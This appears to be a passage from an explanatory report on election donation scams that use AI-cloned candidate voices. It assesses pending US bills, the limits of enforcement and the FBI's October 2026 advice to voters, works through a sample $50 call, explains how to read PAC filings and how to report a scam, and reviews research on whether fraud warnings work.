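| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI media of federal candidates made to influence an election or raise money | Adds an AI-specific ban to the existing one |
| NO FAKES Act | Give people a right to control digital copies of their voice and likeness | Lets the candidate sue, possibly including some makers of cloning tools |
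| AI Fraud Deterrence Act | Raise penalties for fraud committed with AI | Longer sentences for scammers who are caught |

There appears to be no public record that Congress had passed any of these bills by 5 December 2026. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The NO FAKES Act would add the most to current law because it could apply to companies that sell cloning software, which are easier to find than an anonymous caller. The other two bills would mainly add charges or prison time in cases that prosecutors can already bring.

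### Finding the offender

The main obstacle to enforcement is finding the people responsible. Gaps in the law are a smaller problem, since wire fraud law covers a cloned-voice appeal for donations and the ban on posing as a federal candidate was written for this kind of lie. The gaps that remain are narrow. For example, it is uncertain whether the FTC rule protects a challenger.

The evidence for this is indirect, because there is no known prosecution of a donation scam that used a candidate's cloned voice. But the scam PAC operators who went to prison had registered committees, vendors and bank accounts in the United States, and prosecutors convicted them under general criminal laws. The FTC's named defendants were also businesses it could take to court. By contrast, nobody has publicly identified who cloned Paul Vallas's voice in Chicago in 2023, and there appears to be no public report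 of charges against the people who impersonated Susie Wiles and Marco Rubio.

A scammer who has been identified may still avoid prosecution. Someone overseas may be beyond the reach of American courts, and prosecutors bring few scam PAC cases even when the organisers have put their names on federal filings. A fraud that takes $60 from each of 50 donors brings in $3,000, a small sum for a federal investigation that might need phone records, bank records and help from another country.

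## How well the FBI's advice protects a voter or donor

Investigators may never pursue a small fraud, so avoiding the loss is largely up to the people who receive the calls. The FBI gave them six tips in its October 2026 alert. None involves judging whether a voice is real, which is sensible because listeners in experiments did this badly.

| Tip | Scheme it fits best | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
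| Be cautious with unsolicited contact, give no personal data to people you don't know and click no unknown links | False registration notice | A caller the listener seems to know |
| A donation is not an investment and nobody will return it | Investment pool | Very little |
| Check a committee's FEC registration and filings | False PAC | A caller who borrows a real PAC's name |
| Confirm that contact details belong to the organisation | Any impostor | A spoofed phone number |
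| Check a seller's reviews and complaints | Merchandise | A new shop with no history |
| Check your registration through vote.gov | False registration notice | Very little |

The tips on investments and vote.gov are the strongest because people can follow them without having to spot a fake. Someone who remembers that donations never pay a return can reject every campaign investment pool, whoever offers it. A voter who goes to vote.gov, the federal site that directs people to their state's registration service, doesn't have to decide whether a text message was genuine.

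The first tip, not to give personal data to "persons you do not know", is weaker against a clone because a familiar voice makes listeners feel that they know the caller.

The FBI recommends checking sellers with the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects complaints about companies. A shop that opened in September may have no complaints by mid-October because its first customers may still be waiting for their orders. The alert's link to the bureau also wrongly leads to an address on IC3's own site.

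The FEC's database covers only committees that take part in federal elections. If a caller asks someone to support a candidate for governor or sheriff, that person needs a state or local database instead. The FBI doesn't mention this, although it warns that the same schemes have exploited state and local elections.

### Advice written for other kinds of calls

The October alert links to the FBI's *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (2024), which deals directly with cloned voices. Much of its advice on calls is meant for people who hear from a supposed relative and does not suit a call from a candidate.

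Family members can agree on a secret word because they already know each other, but a candidate shares no secret with a stranger. If a campaign announced a word to all its supporters, scammers would soon learn it. A campaign could give each donor a different word, but anyone who stole the list would have them all.

The FBI also suggested listening to tone and word choice to tell a loved one from a clone. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, repeated the tip in *Criminals Increasing Use of Generative AI to Commit Fraud* without limiting it to loved ones. Most voters know only how a candidate speaks in public, which is what a clone copies. The FBI's advice to limit recordings of one's own voice online doesn't help either, because candidates have to speak in public.

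The FBI advises people who get calls from banks and other organisations to hang up, research the organisation's contact details and call it directly. This is also the most useful tip for a candidate's call, because a cloned voice can only deceive people on a call or in a message that the scammer controls. A recipient who finds the campaign's number elsewhere and dials it will reach the campaign, even if better cloning software makes fakes harder to detect by ear. To prevent this, a scammer would have to plant a false number where the recipient looks, or take over the campaign's phone line.

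The October list contains only a weaker version of this advice, a tip to confirm contact details. Someone who followed it literally could look up the number on the screen, find that it belonged to the campaign, and trust the caller, even though the number was spoofed. Call authentication does not always catch spoofed numbers. In New Hampshire, looking up the number would have led to a real Biden supporter, but calling it back exposed the fraud.

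Hanging up also gives people time to act on their doubts. Bhatti and colleagues cite research in which people often went along with scam calls even after expressing suspicion.

### A call that asks for $50

Suppose a voter answers the phone and hears a voice just like Senator Smith's. The caller says the campaign is short of money, asks for $50 by midnight and promises to text a link, which arrives during the call. The voter supports Smith and doesn't doubt the voice.

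The safest response is to hang up and not click the link. The voter can then look up Smith on the FEC's website, which gives the official name and address of the candidate's committee. They can find the campaign's website and phone number from a source unrelated to the call.

| Check | If the call was a scam | If the call was genuine | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the committee named in the text | No such committee, or a real one whose name the scammer borrowed | A registered committee | A real name does not show who called |
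| Compare the link with the campaign's donation page | Usually a different address | The same address, or a payment company's | Many campaigns use outside payment services, so a different address may be genuine |
| Ring the campaign's office | Staff do not recognise the appeal | Staff confirm it | Nobody answers, or staff do not know what an outside fundraiser is doing |
| Donate through the campaign's own site | The scammer gets nothing | The campaign gets $50 | The voter may have found an imitation site |

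The final step makes the others optional. A voter who wants to help Smith can donate on the campaign's site without learning who called. If the call was genuine, the campaign still gets the money, a few minutes late. Treating a real call as a fake therefore does almost no harm, while a voter who trusts a fake call loses $50 and perhaps their card details.

The voter could still end up on a fake website. People imitated John Kerry's campaign site in 2004, and a scammer today could buy an advertisement that puts an imitation above the real site in search results. Using the web address from an old donation receipt or a printed leaflet is safer than searching.

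A registered PAC with "Smith" in its name is harder to deal with. It may have its own website and phone number, and its staff may truthfully confirm that they made the call. The checks would then show only that the PAC exists and is raising money. The voter has to look at its spending to find out what it does with donations.

### How to read a PAC's filing

Registration alone proves little, because a PAC can register by filing a form, and the FEC does not certify that it will spend donations well. Checking for registration does catch some frauds, since the law firm Wiley notes in *FEC Continues to Grapple with Scam PACs* that the operators in more serious cases never register at all.

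The FBI advises donors to check for high fundraising, consulting, compliance and other administrative costs. In an invented example, a PAC has raised $1,000,000.

| Use of the money (invented figures) | Amount | Share of money raised | Part of a $50 donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundraising and consulting | $900,000 | 90% | $45 |
| Supporting candidates | $20,000 | 2% | $1 |
| Other costs and money still in the bank | $80,000 | 8% | $4 |

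Support for candidates includes more than direct contributions. A super PAC should give no money directly to candidates, so a donor has to look at what it spent on advertising for or against them. In *Proposed Commission Actions to Address “Scam PACs”*, an FEC working group proposed showing both kinds of spending on a "PAC Snapshot" page to help the public identify committees that raise large sums and spend little on candidates.

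Donors should also check who has received a PAC's money. ProPublica found that the Conservative Majority Fund had given just $48,400 to candidates and committees. Its main beneficiaries were a political operative, Kelley Rogers, and a fundraising company that had charged it millions of dollars. According to a Los Angeles Times article quoted by Claremont McKenna College, prosecutors said that the two PACs run by Matthew Tunstall and Robert Reyes made more than 275 million robocalls and passed on $19 of their nearly $4 million to campaigns and causes.

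A high cost share suggests that a PAC is a scam but doesn't prove it. A new PAC may spend heavily to find its first donors, and one that saves its money for October advertising will look wasteful in a September filing. Some PACs train volunteers or register voters instead of supporting particular candidates. Truthout notes that scam PACs are hard to identify because their spending often follows no set formula.

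A low cost share can also mislead, because PACs write their own reports. According to the Justice Department, Reyes and his associate Kyle Davies pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included causing false statements to the FEC. A PAC that registers two weeks before an election may not have to report any spending until after the vote. A donor who finds no filings, or cannot interpret them, can give directly to the candidate's committee.

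### Whether warnings reduce fraud

Even good advice helps only if people remember it during the call. No published trial appears to have tested warnings about cloned candidate voices, but researchers have tested warnings about similar frauds.

The most encouraging result concerns investment fraud. Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021), in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?*, randomly assigned 1,976 American adults to watch a three-minute video about fraudsters' techniques, read the same information, or receive no warning. Participants then rated from 1 to 10 how likely they would be to invest in two fraudulent offers and one legitimate one.

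The average rating for the fraudulent offers was 5.41 without a warning, 3.03 after the text and 3.21 after the video. The rating for the legitimate offer fell much less, from 5.14 to 4.51 after the text and 4.80 after the video, so the warnings mainly lowered trust in the fraudulent offers. Two of the techniques the warnings described, promises of huge returns and claims that many others have already joined, also appear in a typical campaign investment pool.

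But six months later, people who had received a single warning were no better at spotting fraud than those who had received none. Only those who got a reminder after three months still did better. Among people with less financial knowledge, those who had read only the text even thought losses less likely than those who had received no warning. The FBI's alert is also text. The experiment could not measure real losses because participants were not risking their own money.

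Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling All Fraud Fighters!*, measured what people actually did. They worked with postal inspectors, who could intercept envelopes addressed to known scammers, and randomly divided 2,253 past victims of mail fraud into three groups. Within four months, 28.6% of those who received nothing had answered another scam, compared with 26.2% of those who received one letter and 23.5% of those who received repeated mailings, according to the project's full report, *Mass Marketing Elder Fraud Intervention* (2023).

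The repeated mailings prevented about one person in 20 from answering another scam. The difference for a single letter was small enough to be due to chance. The warnings were personal and went to people the inspectors knew were victims, and some mailings arrived during the four months of monitoring.

Personal phone calls have worked too. *Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which volunteers called 895 past victims, warned some of them about fraud, and tested everyone with a mock scam two or four weeks later. The warnings made people less susceptible, even when the mock scam differed from the kind the volunteers had described.

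Jensen and colleagues' own study is a closer match to the FBI's alert because it tested a mass message. In September 2020 the Danish bank Spar Nord warned customers over 40 about callers who posed as the bank, the police or other authorities. It told them to hang up on anyone who asked for their personal information and to call the bank, much as the FBI advises. The researchers compared 247 fraud victims with 1,200 other customers, using the age limit and the date of the message to estimate its effect. About 60% of the victims had lost money to phone fraud. None of the statistical models showed a significant reduction in fraud, though with so few victims the study could have missed a small one.

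Training people to recognise suspicious links has had little effect either, which matters for the false registration notice. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation through ten fake phishing campaigns over eight months. Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%, and more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. The wording of the email mattered far more, since some messages fooled 1 or 2% of recipients and others fooled around 30%.

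Most people resist an impostor without special warning, but a sizeable minority do not. In *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, researchers contacted older adults in the name of an invented government agency. While 68.5% did not respond, 16.4% engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of those, or about 12% of everyone contacted, gave personal information.

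These studies suggest that the FBI's alert could protect someone who reads it shortly before a scammer calls. It probably had little effect on total losses, because it was a general notice that most voters would never have seen.

### Timing and federal cooperation

The FBI published the alert 19 days before the vote, late enough for readers to remember it during the last appeals for money. But campaigns had been raising funds for many months, and scammers could have been doing the same. In many states the registration deadline had already passed, so a voter who checked vote.gov and found a real problem might have been too late to fix it.

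The news also took time to spread. The Detroit radio station WJR covered the warning on 27 October, a week before election day. Its summary, *Scammers Using Election Buzz to Target Voters, FBI Says* (2026), mentioned false donation requests and misleading texts, but not AI voices or the FEC's database.

State election offices and technology companies can repeat federal warnings and act on them. The day before the alert, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in Nextgov's *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* that sources saw federal cooperation with states and industry weakening. According to Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), CNN interviewed nearly a dozen election security experts and reported on 1 November that the channels for telling election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since the 2016 vote.

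One cause was the closure of an FBI task force on foreign influence, which had shared information with state and local officials and social media companies, according to the Brennan Center. Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it in February 2025, arguing that this would free resources for more pressing work and prevent abuses of prosecutors' powers. Federal agencies continued to issue warnings, including a joint phishing alert that the FBI and CISA published two days after DiMolfetta's article.

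On 20 October, DiMolfetta reported in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms* that senior lawmakers wanted social media and AI companies to strengthen their safeguards against false voting information and deceptive AI content. With two weeks left before the election, the companies had little time to do so.

These reports are mainly about foreign influence rather than donation fraud. IC3 publishes its alerts directly, so it doesn't need those channels to warn donors. Weaker cooperation would matter more for false registration notices, because a state that learns quickly of an imitation website can warn voters and ask the hosting company to remove it. No public evidence appears to show that weaker cooperation delayed the response to any election scam in 2026.

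### How to report a scam

Someone who has already paid should contact the bank or card company first, since it may still be able to stop or reverse the payment. The FBI asks people to report election scams to IC3 or their local FBI field office, even if they lost nothing. For lies about when or how to vote, the FBI (2026) asks people to contact the field office or use its online tip form, and to include a screenshot of any false social media post.

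A useful fraud report includes:

- the name the caller gave and the organisation the caller claimed to represent
- phone numbers, email addresses and websites, including the texted link
- the date, amount and method of any payment, with the account and bank that received it
- how the contact began, what the caller said or asked for, and what the victim provided

Recording the exact time of the call also helps phone companies trace it. A saved voicemail is better evidence than a memory of the voice, and a screenshot preserves the link without anyone having to open it.

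If the voice sounded like a candidate's, the victim should name the candidate in the complaint and explain any reason to suspect AI, so that IC3 counts the complaint as AI-related. The victim should also tell the real campaign, which can warn other supporters. If several victims report the same link or bank account, their complaints could show that one group is behind the scams.
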